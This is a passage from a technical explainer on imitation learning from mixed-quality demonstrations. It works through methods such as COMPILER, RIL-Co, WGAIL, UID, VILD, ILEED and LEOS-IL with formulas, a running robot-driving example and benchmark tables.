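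Here α is the share of expert demonstrations in the pool. The better pile gets an expert's demonstration unless both are poor, so its expert share is 1 − (1 − α)², or 2α − α². The worse pile gets one only if both come from experts, so its share is α². At α = 0.3, the piles are 51% and 9% expert. Neither is clean enough to imitate directly, but subtracting one from the other removes the poor behaviour:

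ρ_good = [(1 + α)/(2α)] ρ_better − [(1 − α)/(2α)] ρ_worse.

At α = 0.3, the coefficients are 2.17 and 1.17, so the poor share is 2.17 × 49% − 1.17 × 91%, which is zero apart from rounding. At α = 0.05, the coefficients rise to 10.5 and 9.5, which multiplies sampling errors in either pile about tenfold.

Training on a difference can also lead to overfitting, so COMPILER, the method by Cai and colleagues, moves the negative term to the agent's side, much as IC-GAIL does. The discriminator compares the better pile with a mixture of the agent's behaviour and the worse pile. At α = 0.3, this mixture is 46% agent and 54% worse pile.

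If the engineers don't know α, they can use a version called COMPILER-E, which estimates it from how much the piles overlap. The better pile equals a mixture of the worse pile and pure expert behaviour, with the worse pile making up a share β = (1 − α)/(1 + α). The program trains a classifier to tell the piles apart, estimates β from the classifier's outputs, and calculates α = (1 − β)/(1 + β). It then discards the demonstrations that look most out of place in each pile and repeats the process. Engineers can also estimate α from the experts' share of the worse pile, but that share is tiny when experts are rare, and in tests this approach greatly overestimated α.

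The estimate depends on poor operators doing some things that experts never do. Suppose instead that α is 0.5, and that experts roll into the cycle lane 10% of the time and everyone else 80% of the time. Even with unlimited data, the method would estimate α as 0.39 and reconstruct an expert who never rolls into the lane. This would misrepresent the real experts, although the reconstructed expert would drive better than they do.

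Cai and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated locomotion tasks, with 100 demonstrations each from one expert program and two weaker ones. The table shows the rewards when only 10% of the demonstrations came from the expert. CAIL received labels for 5% of the demonstrations.

| Task | GAIL on the better pile | CAIL | COMPILER | COMPILER-E | GAIL on expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
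| Hopper | 2,890 | 1,663 | 2,968 | 3,305 | 3,205 |
| Walker2d | 2,884 | 2,024 | 3,343 | 3,365 | 3,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 862 | 729 | 923 | 893 | 1,195 |
| Swimmer | 75 | 50 | 99 | 90 | 100 |

On three of the tasks, at least one version came close to GAIL trained on expert data. With 50% expert demonstrations, CAIL was slightly better than COMPILER on Hopper and Swimmer but worse on the other two tasks.

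GAIL also did surprisingly well without any correction. On Walker2d, 81% of the better pile came from the weaker programs. Its average demonstration would earn about 1,090 if those programs contributed equally, yet GAIL earned 2,884. One possible reason is that weak walkers fall early and leave short recordings, so they contribute less data. GAIL's always-positive reward also encourages the agent to stay upright. In a crowd, poor demonstrators who hesitate would instead leave longer recordings and contribute more data.

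The simulated annotators never ranked a mixed pair in the wrong order. If real annotators did so with probability e, the expert share of the subtraction formula's target would be 1 − 2(1 − α)e. With α = 0.3 and e = 0.2, that share would be only 72%. Cai and colleagues tested robustness by changing the value of α given to the method by up to 5%, and performance stayed above 96% of normal. They leave multiple annotators who make mistakes to future work.

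### Reusing scores from another robot

If people have already scored demonstrations in a simulator or on a different robot, engineers may be able to reuse those scores. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) train a network to predict scores in the first environment from an internal code for each state–action pair. They train a second network to translate behaviour in the new environment into the same code, using discriminators to make the two sets of codes indistinguishable. The discriminators take sequences of steps as input as well as single steps, which helps match the stages of a task in the right order.

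One test transferred scores from a simulated arm with seven joints to a new arm with only five working joints. The success rate was 42.8% with ordinary GAIL, 92.8% with transferred scores and 100% with the true scores. In a harder version, where the recorded states had less in common, the rates were 21.2%, 52.4% and 59.6%. Transferring scores from a simulated arm to a real one also beat GAIL at putting a cube on a shelf.

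The method assumes that every action on one robot has a counterpart on the other with corresponding results. It also cannot correct bias in the original scores. If the first crowd compressed its scores, the new robot's scores would be compressed too.

### How later comparisons rank the methods

By 2024, newer methods had outperformed 2IWIL and IC-GAIL in published comparisons. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) proposes UID, which uses no scores, and reports that 2IWIL was only slightly behind it on two of three locomotion tasks. Both 2IWIL and IC-GAIL generally did much better than two methods that learn a reward from ranked demonstrations.

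However, 2IWIL may have been at a disadvantage, because the scores in this comparison were the normalised rewards of the programs that made the demonstrations, which are not the same as r. An unfinished program that earns 60% of the expert's reward would score 0.6, even if the expert never behaves that way and the correct score is zero. Using rewards as scores therefore causes the same kind of compression that turned 90/10 into 64/36.

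Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, repair poor demonstrations instead of giving them less weight. They train a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, on a few demonstrations known to be good. They then add noise to the poor demonstrations and use the model to clean them. GAIL trained on the cleaned demonstrations outperformed 2IWIL and IC-GAIL on simulated locomotion tasks.

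They again used normalised rewards as scores. The poor demonstrations earned less than 20% of the expert's reward, so the scores were less compressed. But the researchers had made these demonstrations by adding random noise to an expert's actions, the kind of flaw a denoising method should handle best. Shaky steering in the town square might resemble this noise, but rolling into the cycle lane without looking is a consistent habit, and a low score could mark it as bad directly.

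## Learning when nobody has marked the bad demonstrations

Scores, rankings and sorted piles all require someone to look at the recordings. Suppose the engineers have only the pool of recordings, with no names or marks. At the cycle lane, 70% of operators roll out and 30% wait, and the recordings would be identical whichever was the mistake. A method that sorts this pool therefore needs an assumption about which part is good. The methods below differ mainly in that assumption.

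### RIL-Co and symmetric losses

Tangkaratt and colleagues call their method RIL-Co, short for robust imitation learning with co-pseudo-labelling. It trains a classifier to separate good behaviour from poor, although the engineers have no pure sample of either. The classifier gives each state–action pair a score g, which is positive for good behaviour. A pair labelled "good" costs ℓ(g), and a pair labelled "poor" costs ℓ(−g). The loss is symmetric if, for every score,

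ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = c,

where c is a constant.

GAIL's log loss isn't symmetric. Suppose the same state–action pair appears once under each label. The log losses for the two copies sum to 1.39 if D is 0.5 and 3.05 if D is 0.95, so the pair pulls D towards 0.5. The sigmoid loss is symmetric. It is 1 − D for one label and D for the other, so the two losses always sum to 1 and the copies cancel out. Only a surplus of copies under one label affects the classifier.

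RIL-Co labels the whole human pool "good", although only a share α of it is. Under "poor" it puts a mixture of poor human behaviour and the agent's own, λρ_poor + (1 − λ)ρ_π. Tangkaratt and colleagues assume that the agent's behaviour is itself a mixture,

ρ_π = κ ρ_good + (1 − κ) ρ_poor,

where κ rises from about 0 to 1 as the agent learns. The "poor" side then has a good share of κ(1 − λ). Let R(p, q) be the classifier's risk, its average loss when p has the label "good", q has the label "poor" and both sides count equally. Replacing ℓ(g) with c − ℓ(−g) for every wrongly labelled example gives Lemma 1:

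R(human pool, "poor" side) = [α − κ(1 − λ)] R(ρ_good, ρ_poor) + constant.

If α is 0.7, κ is 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the bracket is 0.5. Contamination then halves the risk but doesn't change which classifier minimizes it, so the classifier that best separates the two impure sides also best separates good from poor, and finding it doesn't require knowing α.

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) give the same result for any two mixtures with different good shares in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*. If the loss isn't symmetric, the constant becomes a term that depends on the classifier and can move the minimum. Even a symmetric loss needs more data when the mixtures are similar. For a related ranking problem, Charoenphakdee et al. prove an error bound that is inversely proportional to the difference in good shares. In RIL-Co with α = 0.6, that difference shrinks from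 0.6 to 0.1 as the agent improves. A bound of this form would become six times looser, and offsetting that would take about 36 times as much data.

The policy receives a reward of ℓ(−g), which equals D for the sigmoid loss. The policy with the highest reward is the good one (Theorem 1). The proof is that good behaviour receives more reward than poor behaviour on average, so the best mixture has κ = 1.

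The theorem depends on the agent being limited to mixtures. In the example, suppose good and poor operators are at the kerb equally often. The best classifier gives stopping a reward of 1 and going a reward of 0, so the good policy, which stops 90% of the time, earns 0.9 on average. A robot that can choose any policy earns more by always stopping, and with α = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, retraining the classifier doesn't change that. The robot would then exaggerate whatever distinguishes good operators from poor ones instead of reproducing how good operators behave.

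### Co-pseudo-labelling

The "poor" side needs examples of poor human behaviour, which nobody has marked. RIL-Co uses two classifiers to find them:

1. Split the recordings into two halves, and give each classifier one half as its "good" examples.
2. Run the current policy for 640 steps.
3. Have the second classifier score 640 recordings from its own half, and pass the 128 it most confidently rates as poor to the first classifier. Do the same in the other direction.
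4. Update each classifier. Its "poor" side contains the recordings it received and the agent's rollouts, with weights of λ and 1 − λ.
5. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, using the first classifier's scores for the reward.

The engineers repeat steps 2 to 5 until the policy stops improving. A single classifier trained on its own guesses would grow more confident in them even when they were wrong. Having two classifiers exchange guesses reduces this risk, but it doesn't help if both make the same mistake.

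### What a wrong majority does

Lemma 1 is useful only while α is greater than κ(1 − λ). Tangkaratt and colleagues assume that α is above 0.5 and set λ to 0.5, which keeps the bracket positive however good the agent becomes. The table shows its value for a pool that meets this assumption and one that doesn't:

| Agent's good share κ | Bracket at α = 0.7 | Bracket at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
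| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

With α = 0.4, training starts in the right direction even though most of the data is poor, because the untrained agent's behaviour makes the "poor" side even worse. As the agent improves, it adds more good behaviour to the "poor" side. At κ = 0.8, both sides are 40% good, so the classifier has no difference to learn from. Above 0.8, the sign reverses, and the classifier lowers its risk by scoring poor behaviour higher.

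The paper doesn't follow training beyond this point, but the lemma suggests that if the sample of poor human behaviour stays accurate, the reversed rewards push the agent back and it settles near κ = 0.8. In general, it would settle at the smaller of α/(1 − λ) and 1. This is still an improvement on the pool. Setting λ to zero, as GAIL in effect does, gives κ = α, which is the mixture policy.

The second outcome is worse, because the agent ends up copying only the poor operators. The classifiers choose the sample, so once their scores reverse, they pass on good recordings as examples of poor behaviour. The good share of the "poor" side becomes λ + (1 − λ)κ, which is at least 0.5. It therefore stays above 0.4 however badly the agent behaves, and the reversal sustains itself. With α = 0.7, the reversal would correct itself, because this share would fall below 0.7 as the agent got worse.

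These two conditions also help explain the choice of λ. The sign stays positive for every agent if α is at least 1 − λ, and a reversal corrects itself if α is above λ. Setting λ to 0.7 would relax the first requirement to 30% good data but raise the second to 70%, whereas λ = 0.5 meets both with a bare majority of good data. Tangkaratt and colleagues give a simpler reason, that guessed labels shouldn't outweigh the agent's real rollouts.

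This analysis assumes unlimited data and classifiers that reach their minimum loss in every round. It also treats poor behaviour as a single distribution, although operators who hesitate have little in common with those who speed. An untrained robot may also do things that no mixture of the operators' behaviour would include, such as spinning on the spot. A real training run is therefore unlikely to turn at exactly 0.8.

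### How RIL-Co performed

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on four simulated locomotion tasks. One well-trained program supplied the good data, and five less-trained versions supplied the poor data, which made up 0% to 43% of the pool, so good data was always in the majority. RIL-Co outperformed the other methods once the poor share reached 20%. On clean data GAIL tended to do better, perhaps because the guessed labels add bias. A version of GAIL with a symmetric loss but no guessed labels was less robust than RIL-Co, as the lemma predicts for λ = 0. RIL-Co also did worse with log loss or a single classifier.

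Other researchers have had mixed results with RIL-Co. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Good Better Best*, trained it on demonstrations from an expert program with different amounts of noise in its actions. It matched the expert on a simulated humanoid, though unstably, and failed on the running task HalfCheetah. They attribute this failure to a lack of expert data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they describe the HalfCheetah data as fairly balanced and the data for two other tasks as mostly noisy. *RILe* (2024) reports a score of 576 for RIL-Co on the humanoid with noise-free data, compared with 5,709 for GAIL. A gap that large looks more like a failure to train than a small bias from guessed labels, so RIL-Co may be sensitive to its settings.

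*A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) describes BCND, a form of behaviour cloning that retrains repeatedly, weighting each recorded action by the probability that the previous policy gave it. The first policy is an ordinary clone, and each round has the same effect as lowering the temperature further. BCND has no discriminator, but it too reaches the optimal policy only if most of the data is optimal.

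Liu, Tang and colleagues instead use a median of means in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022). Roughly, they average the loss within separate batches of recordings and use the median of those averages, so that a few extreme batches can't dominate. They prove that the method tolerates a constant fraction of arbitrary outliers. But the median still reflects most of the batches, so it offers little protection against a mistake that most operators share.

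### WGAIL: weights from the discriminator and the policy

Weighted GAIL, or WGAIL, comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*. Like 2IWIL, it gives each human recording a weight w:

min_π max_D E_human[w(s,a) log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))].

WGAIL calculates its weights during training instead of getting them from quality scores, as 2IWIL does. The theory starts from the advantage A(s,a), which is how much more total reward the crowd's policy would earn by taking action a in state s than by choosing as it usually does. Wang and colleagues show that weights of e^(A/β) produce a target policy at least as good as the crowd's. The constant β controls how far the target may move from the data.

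Nobody knows the advantage, because nobody has written down the reward. WGAIL replaces it with log π_human(a|s), the logarithm of how often people choose the action, using an earlier result from adversarial imitation. The weight is then

w(s,a) = [π(a|s) × D(s,a)/(1 − D(s,a))]^(1/(β+1)),

where π is the agent's policy. The program already has every quantity in this formula. It does need a nearly optimal discriminator, so WGAIL estimates the weights early in training, when the discriminator easily tells the agent from the humans.

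That replacement determines what WGAIL converges to. With a perfect discriminator, the formula reduces to w = π_human(a|s)^(1/β), and the target becomes proportional to π_human(a|s)^(1+1/β). This is the crowd's policy at a temperature of β/(β + 1), and Wang and colleagues compare it to a lower temperature. At the cycle lane, setting β to 1 raises the chance of rolling out from 70% to 84%. The discriminator's rewards don't bring the chance back to 70%, because the weights also change the discriminator's target.

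Unlike RIL-Co, WGAIL doesn't always need a majority of good demonstrations. Wang and colleagues expect good demonstrations to cluster and mistakes to differ from one another. If 30% of operators take the right action and the rest split evenly between seven wrong ones, β = 1 raises the right action's share to 56%. If the other 70% all make the same mistake, the right action's share falls to 16%.

They tested WGAIL on four locomotion tasks with half the demonstrations from a fully trained program and half from a weaker version of it. The table shows how far each agent travelled:

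| Task | GAIL | 2IWIL | WGAIL | Fully trained program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 114 | 130 | 182 | 178 |
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 86 | 190 | 196 |
| Walker2d | 10.8 | 11.7 | 18.1 | 24.7 |
| Hopper | 11.8 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 18.6 |

2IWIL again used normalised rewards as its scores in this test, which may have lowered its performance. The learned weights tracked demonstration quality. When three programs supplied equal shares of the Ant data, their average weights were 0.587, 0.141 and 0.007, from most to least skilled.

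On Ant, WGAIL still improved on GAIL when only 25% of the data was optimal, but both failed at 12.5%. WGAIL may have coped with so little optimal data because a half-trained program acts more randomly than a finished one, so each particular mistake is rare. It would not have that advantage with careless operators who make the same mistake every time. On Atari games, the improvement over GAIL was mostly minor. In Pong, for example, WGAIL scored −6.0 and GAIL −6.7, while the expert scored 21.

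*Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and Du, 2021) proposed a simpler alternative in which each demonstration has a weight of 0 or 1, so training either uses it or discards it.

### UID: treating the pool as unlabelled

In UID, Wang and colleagues leave the human recordings unlabelled instead of counting them all as good. They borrow from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on examples of one known class and a mixed set that may contain more of the same. Here the known class is the agent's current behaviour. UID assumes that a share η of the pool resembles it:

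ρ_human = η ρ_match + (1 − η) ρ_rest.

The discriminator should accept only the rest. The engineers can't observe ρ_match, so UID uses the agent's own rollouts in its place and subtracts them from the pool:

min_π max_D min{0, E_human[log D] − η E_π[log D]} + η E_π[log(1 − D)].

The inner minimum is a safeguard because an average of log D over real examples can't be positive, but with limited data the subtraction could give a positive estimate.

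UID assumes that a beginner behaves like the poor operators. Subtracting behaviour like the agent's then leaves mostly good behaviour to imitate. From the objective, the best discriminator is

D* = 1 − η ρ_π/ρ_human

wherever this is positive. (The paper's version has η and 1 − η the wrong way round, which doesn't affect its conclusion.) With η = 0.5, the rewards at the cycle lane are:

| Robot rolls out | UID: roll out | UID: wait | GAIL: roll out | GAIL: wait |
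|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.39 | 2.48 | 0.55 | 1.95 |
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first row, UID pushes a careless beginner towards waiting more strongly than GAIL does. In the second, the robot matches the crowd and neither method favours either action. Wang and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, in general, the objective is lowest when ρ_π = ρ_human. So UID, like GAIL, ultimately trains the agent to match the mixture policy, including its errors. Wang and colleagues call UID self-paced because the agent learns from the good demonstrations first and gradually takes in the others.

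Any advantage over GAIL must therefore come from the path that training takes or from stopping early. The experiments are consistent with this, since the discriminator became less accurate at recognising good demonstrations as training went on. UID's initial push also depends on how the untrained robot behaves. If it happened to stand still at the kerb, UID would first push it towards rolling out.

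On three locomotion tasks, with two kinds of flawed demonstrations, UID raised the rewards of GAIL and a related method by 8% to 52%. The improvement over GAIL was statistically significant in four of six comparisons. On Ant, WGAIL did best when half the data was optimal, but it was no better than GAIL when less than 25% was. UID stayed ahead of GAIL down to about 17%. An η of 0.7 usually worked best, but engineers without a reward function would have no easy way to tune η.

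UID is also the only one of the three methods that its developers tested on human data. They used ten recordings of people steering a robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, and counted three as optimal. UID outperformed the four methods they compared it with. This is encouraging, but ten recordings from one task are limited evidence of how UID would perform with a large crowd.

Pan and colleagues later tested RIL-Co and WGAIL as baselines on pools in which 50% and 10% of the demonstrations were good. Both methods got less than half the reward of GAIL trained on only the good demonstrations.

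### What replaces the trusted label

The cycle lane makes the differences easier to compare. Suppose that waiting is right, every operator is consistent, and training reaches each method's theoretical end point. The last two columns show how often the robot rolls out:

| Method | What replaces a trusted label | 70 of 100 operators roll out | 5 of 100 operators roll out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Nothing; all human data counts as good | 70% | 5% |
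| RIL-Co (λ = 0.5) | A good majority and a beginner who resembles the poor operators | 40% or 100% | 0% |
| WGAIL (β = 1) | The popularity of each action | 84% | 0.3% |
| UID | Contrast with the agent's current behaviour | 70% | 5% |

The third column gives two possible results for RIL-Co because its classifiers may or may not keep identifying the right recordings as poor. WGAIL makes the robot more careless than the crowd. With UID, the robot ends up as careless as the crowd, though it may be more careful partway through training.

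Engineers therefore need information from outside the pool to choose a method. If most operators are careful, RIL-Co and WGAIL should both help. If careful operators are a minority but everyone else errs in different ways, WGAIL is the better choice. If most operators share one bad habit, none of these methods will reliably remove it.

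## Estimating how skilled each demonstrator is

Engineers can't tell from anonymous recordings whether the mistake at the cycle lane is rolling out or waiting. With little effort, they can also log who drove, which lets them see which behaviours occur together in the same people, though a name alone doesn't reveal anyone's skill. Suppose the 30 operators who wait at the cycle lane also slow down for children, and the other 70 do neither. An engineer who knows that slowing down for children is right can infer that the 30 are probably the better drivers, and that waiting is probably right too, even though only a minority do it.

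Three methods use this idea to estimate each demonstrator's skill. They differ mainly in how they model mistakes. VILD models a mistake as a noisy version of the right action, ILEED as a random action, and LEOS-IL as an action from a second, worse policy that all the demonstrators share.

### VILD: mistakes as noise around the right action

VILD comes from Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*. In their model every operator intends the same good action a, but the robot receives

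u = a + noise,

where the noise follows a bell curve with a variance of C_k for operator k. Skilled operators have a small C_k. If nobody logged the names, the engineers can treat each recording as coming from a different operator.

Fitting this model by supervised learning would extend Raykar and colleagues' approach from labels to actions, but the resulting policy would suffer from compounding errors. VILD therefore learns a reward function as well, and repeats four steps:

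1. For each recorded action u, infer which action the operator intended. A likely candidate has a high reward and a low distance penalty, (u − a)²/(2C_k).
2. Re-estimate each operator's C_k from the distances between the recorded and intended actions.
3. Update the reward function so that intended actions earn more and the robot's current behaviour earns less.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on this reward.

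For example, suppose an operator steers at 30° in a state where the reward function favours 10°, with a standard deviation of 5°. If the operator's noise has a standard deviation of 2°, VILD infers an intended angle of about 27°. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20°, VILD infers about 11°, so the recording hardly changes the reward function.

In step 3, VILD also samples operators in proportion to 1/C_k, so it picks steady ones more often. With only these two operators, it would pick the steady one 100 times as often as the other. Partially correcting for the uneven sampling would leave the steady operator with about 50 times as much influence.

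An earlier version of the paper, *VILD* (2019), gives results for ten simulated demonstrators with different amounts of noise:

| Task | GAIL | VILD, equal sampling | VILD, favouring steady operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 551 | 1,848 | 4,559 |
| Ant | 209 | 1,426 | 3,719 |
| Walker2d | 1,410 | 2,132 | 3,470 |
| Humanoid | 284 | 4,840 | 3,781 |

On the first three tasks, most of the improvement came from the uneven sampling. VILD ranked the demonstrators' skill accurately, but its noise estimates were less accurate for the least skilled. It also performed well when the noise varied over time and grew with the size of the action, as it does in human movement.

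In both tests, however, the errors were centred on the good action. VILD's policy centres its choices on a single preferred action in each state, so a consistent bad habit could mislead it. If 70 operators roll out at nearly the same speed and 30 stop, the model fits the data best by treating rolling out as the intended action. It would then give the 30 careful operators a large variance and rank them least skilled.

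### ILEED: skill that depends on the situation

Someone may judge pedestrians well and bicycles badly, which a single number can't express. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced ILEED, which lets a person's expertise vary by state:

e_i(s) = σ(f(s) · w_i).

Here f(s) lists how much each of several skills matters in state s, w_i lists how good person i is at each skill, and σ turns their product into a number between 0 and 1. When there are |A| possible actions, the person behaves according to

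π_i(a|s) = e_i(s) π_good(a|s) + (1 − e_i(s))/|A|.

A demonstrator with an expertise of 1 acts like the good policy, and one with an expertise of 0 chooses actions at random. For continuous actions, lower expertise widens the spread around the good policy's preferred actions. ILEED fits the policy, the state features and each demonstrator's skills together, choosing the values that make the recorded actions most probable (maximum likelihood). If everyone's expertise is set to 1, ILEED becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

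In one of the paper's examples, the good policy chooses between three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. One demonstrator reproduces these probabilities. The other has an expertise of 1/7 in that state and produces 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Behaviour cloning averages the two and learns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while ILEED can recover the original probabilities. ILEED can identify the better demonstrator because adding random actions makes probabilities more even, so only the second demonstrator could be a noisy version of the other.

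Even so, the likelihood doesn't always identify one policy. Suppose Ana stops 80% of the time in a state with two actions, and Ben stops 65% of the time. The good policy might stop 80% of the time, which gives Ana an expertise of 1 and Ben 0.5. It might also stop every time, which gives them 0.6 and 0.3. Both explanations fit the data from that state equally well. Beliaev and colleagues prove that linking states through shared skills can remove the ambiguity, because lowering Ana's expertise in one state then changes it in others, where the new values may not fit the data. The proof assumes the engineers know the correct state features, but in practice ILEED has to learn them.

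ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. The settings included simulated grid worlds and recordings of six people using a robot arm to put a nut on a rod. With data from only the two least skilled people, ILEED succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the strongest form of behaviour cloning. With only the two most skilled, the rates were 72.7% and 66.0%. With data from all six, which most resembled data from a crowd, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time.

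In chess endings, ILEED's average expertise estimates rose with player rating across five groups, from 0.921 for the lowest-rated group to 0.933 for the highest.

These tests on human data used one expertise value per person, because letting it vary by state hadn't improved performance. Letting it vary did help in a simulation where three demonstrators were each skilled at a different task and acted almost randomly in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator, 0.19 for a version of ILEED with fixed expertise, and 0.10 for behaviour cloning. The mistakes in this simulation were random, as ILEED assumes. It is less clear how well ILEED would separate real operators who are careless in some places but make the same mistakes each time.

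### LEOS-IL: predicting who acted

Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, allows any pattern of mistakes, provided that all demonstrators share it. It uses the mixture ρ_i = α_i ρ_good + (1 − α_i) ρ_bad, in which only the expertise level α_i differs between people.

The method first trains a classifier to predict who produced a given state–action pair, using the names in the log as labels. If Ana is more skilled than Ben, good behaviour should look more like hers, so the predicted probability that Ana acted is evidence about the action's quality.

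The exact conversion comes from Lu, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification*. They had in mind problems such as finding sick patients in unlabelled records from several areas, when the only known facts are the areas' disease rates. In LEOS-IL, each demonstrator takes the place of an area. If x is a state–action pair and r is its quality score, then

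P(i|x) = μ_i[(α_i − α′)r + α′(1 − α_i)] / Σ_j μ_j[(α_j − α′)r + α′(1 − α_j)].

Here μ_i is person i's share of the recordings, and α′ is the assumed share of good behaviour where the engineers will use the score. Pan and colleagues set α′ to 0.5, which reduces the formula to

P(i|x) ∝ μ_i[α_i r + (1 − α_i)(1 − r)].

The first term in the bracket is the chance that person i was behaving well, weighted by the evidence that x is good. The second is the same for poor behaviour. The table shows the probability that Ana acted if she and Ben supply equal amounts of data:

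| Quality score r | Ana's α = 0.9, Ben's α = 0.1 | Ana's α = 0.15, Ben's α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 75% |

In the middle column, a poor action gets a score of 0.5 only if the classifier overestimates Ana's probability by 40 percentage points, but in the last column an overestimate of three points is enough. Therefore, when skill levels are close and most behaviour is poor, small classification errors can make many poor actions look good.

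The program uses the formula as the classifier's last layer, so training the classifier to predict names also trains the quality score inside it, and the program doesn't need to run the formula backwards.

### Estimating skill and quality together

Lu and colleagues assume that the α_i are known. LEOS-IL has to estimate them, and does so by alternating between people and actions, much as Dawid and Skene alternated between observers and labels:

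1. Give each person a random expertise level between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the quality score with these levels in the formula.
3. Set each person's level to the share of their recordings that score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. If the estimated levels have a variance below 0.0005, start again with new random levels.
6. Ask an expert whether a few of the recordings are good. If most of the answers contradict the scores, replace every r with 1 − r and every α_i with 1 − α_i.

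Step 3 treats a score of 0.51 as fully good, so it is accurate only when good and poor operators rarely do the same things. In the earlier kerb example, good operators supplied 37.5% of the recordings, but a count like this would give 46% because it also includes the times when poor operators stopped.

Step 5 is meant to reject solutions in which everyone appears equally skilled, but it would also reject a correct answer if the crowd were sufficiently uniform. For example, six people with levels spread evenly from 0.07 to 0.13 have a variance of only 0.0004.

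### What names alone cannot settle

If every α_i is the same, the bracket in the formula is the same for everyone, and P(i|x) equals μ_i whatever the quality of x. The classifier can then only learn who contributed the most data. Knowing who contributed which data is therefore useful only if at least two people differ in skill.

Different skill levels are still not enough. Suppose Ana waits at the cycle lane 70% of the time and Ben 40% of the time. All of these explanations fit:

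| Good policy waits | Poor policy waits | Ana's α | Ben's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

More recordings wouldn't help, because each row predicts exactly the same behaviour from Ana and Ben. Lu and colleagues note that unlabelled data can't reveal these shares without further assumptions.

Pan and colleagues assume that the data contain anchor points, which are state–action pairs that almost certainly come from the good policy or almost certainly from the poor one. If waiting and rolling out are both anchor points, only the first and last rows remain. But if good operators really roll out 10% of the time, as in the second row, that assumption is wrong and makes the estimated good policy stricter than any good operator.

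The first and last rows are opposites, and choosing between them requires information from outside the recordings. Dawid and Skene's method relies on the majority to avoid this inversion, while LEOS-IL relies on an expert. A single reliable answer about a clear case is enough to tell which side is good, even if most of the data is poor.

The answer can mislead if the score it checks is wrong. If 90% of the scores are on the correct side of 0.5, checking one randomly chosen recording has a 10% chance of reversing a correct solution. Checking five and taking the majority reduces that chance to below 1%. Pan and colleagues used five in their main tests, but a single query gave similar results in a separate test on Ant.

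### Refining the score while the robot learns

After this first stage, the quality score has seen only human recordings, while an untrained robot soon reaches unfamiliar states. LEOS-IL therefore keeps updating the score during reinforcement learning:

1. Run the current policy and record its behaviour.
2. Update the score. It must still help predict who made each human recording, while a penalty discourages high scores for the robot's behaviour. A third term trains the score on blends of the robot's behaviour and the best human recordings, so that it changes gradually between them.
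3. Select the highest-scoring fraction k of the human recordings as the new set of good examples.
4. Update the policy with −log(1 − r) as its reward.

Once the robot behaves well, the penalty in step 2 starts to punish good behaviour, as GAIL's discriminator does. To limit this, LEOS-IL freezes the set of good examples once the set has almost stopped changing. On Ant, with a wide range of demonstrator expertise, LEOS-IL scored 6,085 with freezing and 2,130 without it.

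Even with a perfect score, the robot may exaggerate what good operators do, as it can with RIL-Co. At the kerb, the earlier quality scores would give rewards of 1.31 for stopping and 0.07 for going. If those rewards stayed fixed, the robot would always stop. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They prove that the robot's policy matches the good one under a condition that rules out gaining reward by concentrating on the highest-scoring behaviour. The kerb example doesn't meet that condition.

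### The benchmark

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL with six simulated demonstrators, each supplying 5,000 state–action pairs. In the wide test, their expertise levels were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, so half the data was good. In the narrow test, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, so only a tenth was good. The last column shows GAIL trained on only the good data:

| Task and test | GAIL | RIL-Co | WGAIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good data only |
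|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, wide | 1,387 | 102 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, wide | 3,036 | 1,632 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer, wide | 77 | 29 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d, wide | 949 | 1,187 | 665 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant, narrow | 1,440 | 2 | 972 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah, narrow | 3,163 | 964 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer, narrow | 37 | 45 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
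| Walker2d, narrow | 738 | 1,140 | 704 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL clearly outperformed the methods that ignore demonstrators' names. ILEED uses the names too, but on Ant in the wide test it scored only 1,428, close to behaviour cloning's 1,342. ILEED's assumption that mistakes are random may explain the low score, since the mistakes here came from a half-trained program and followed consistent patterns.

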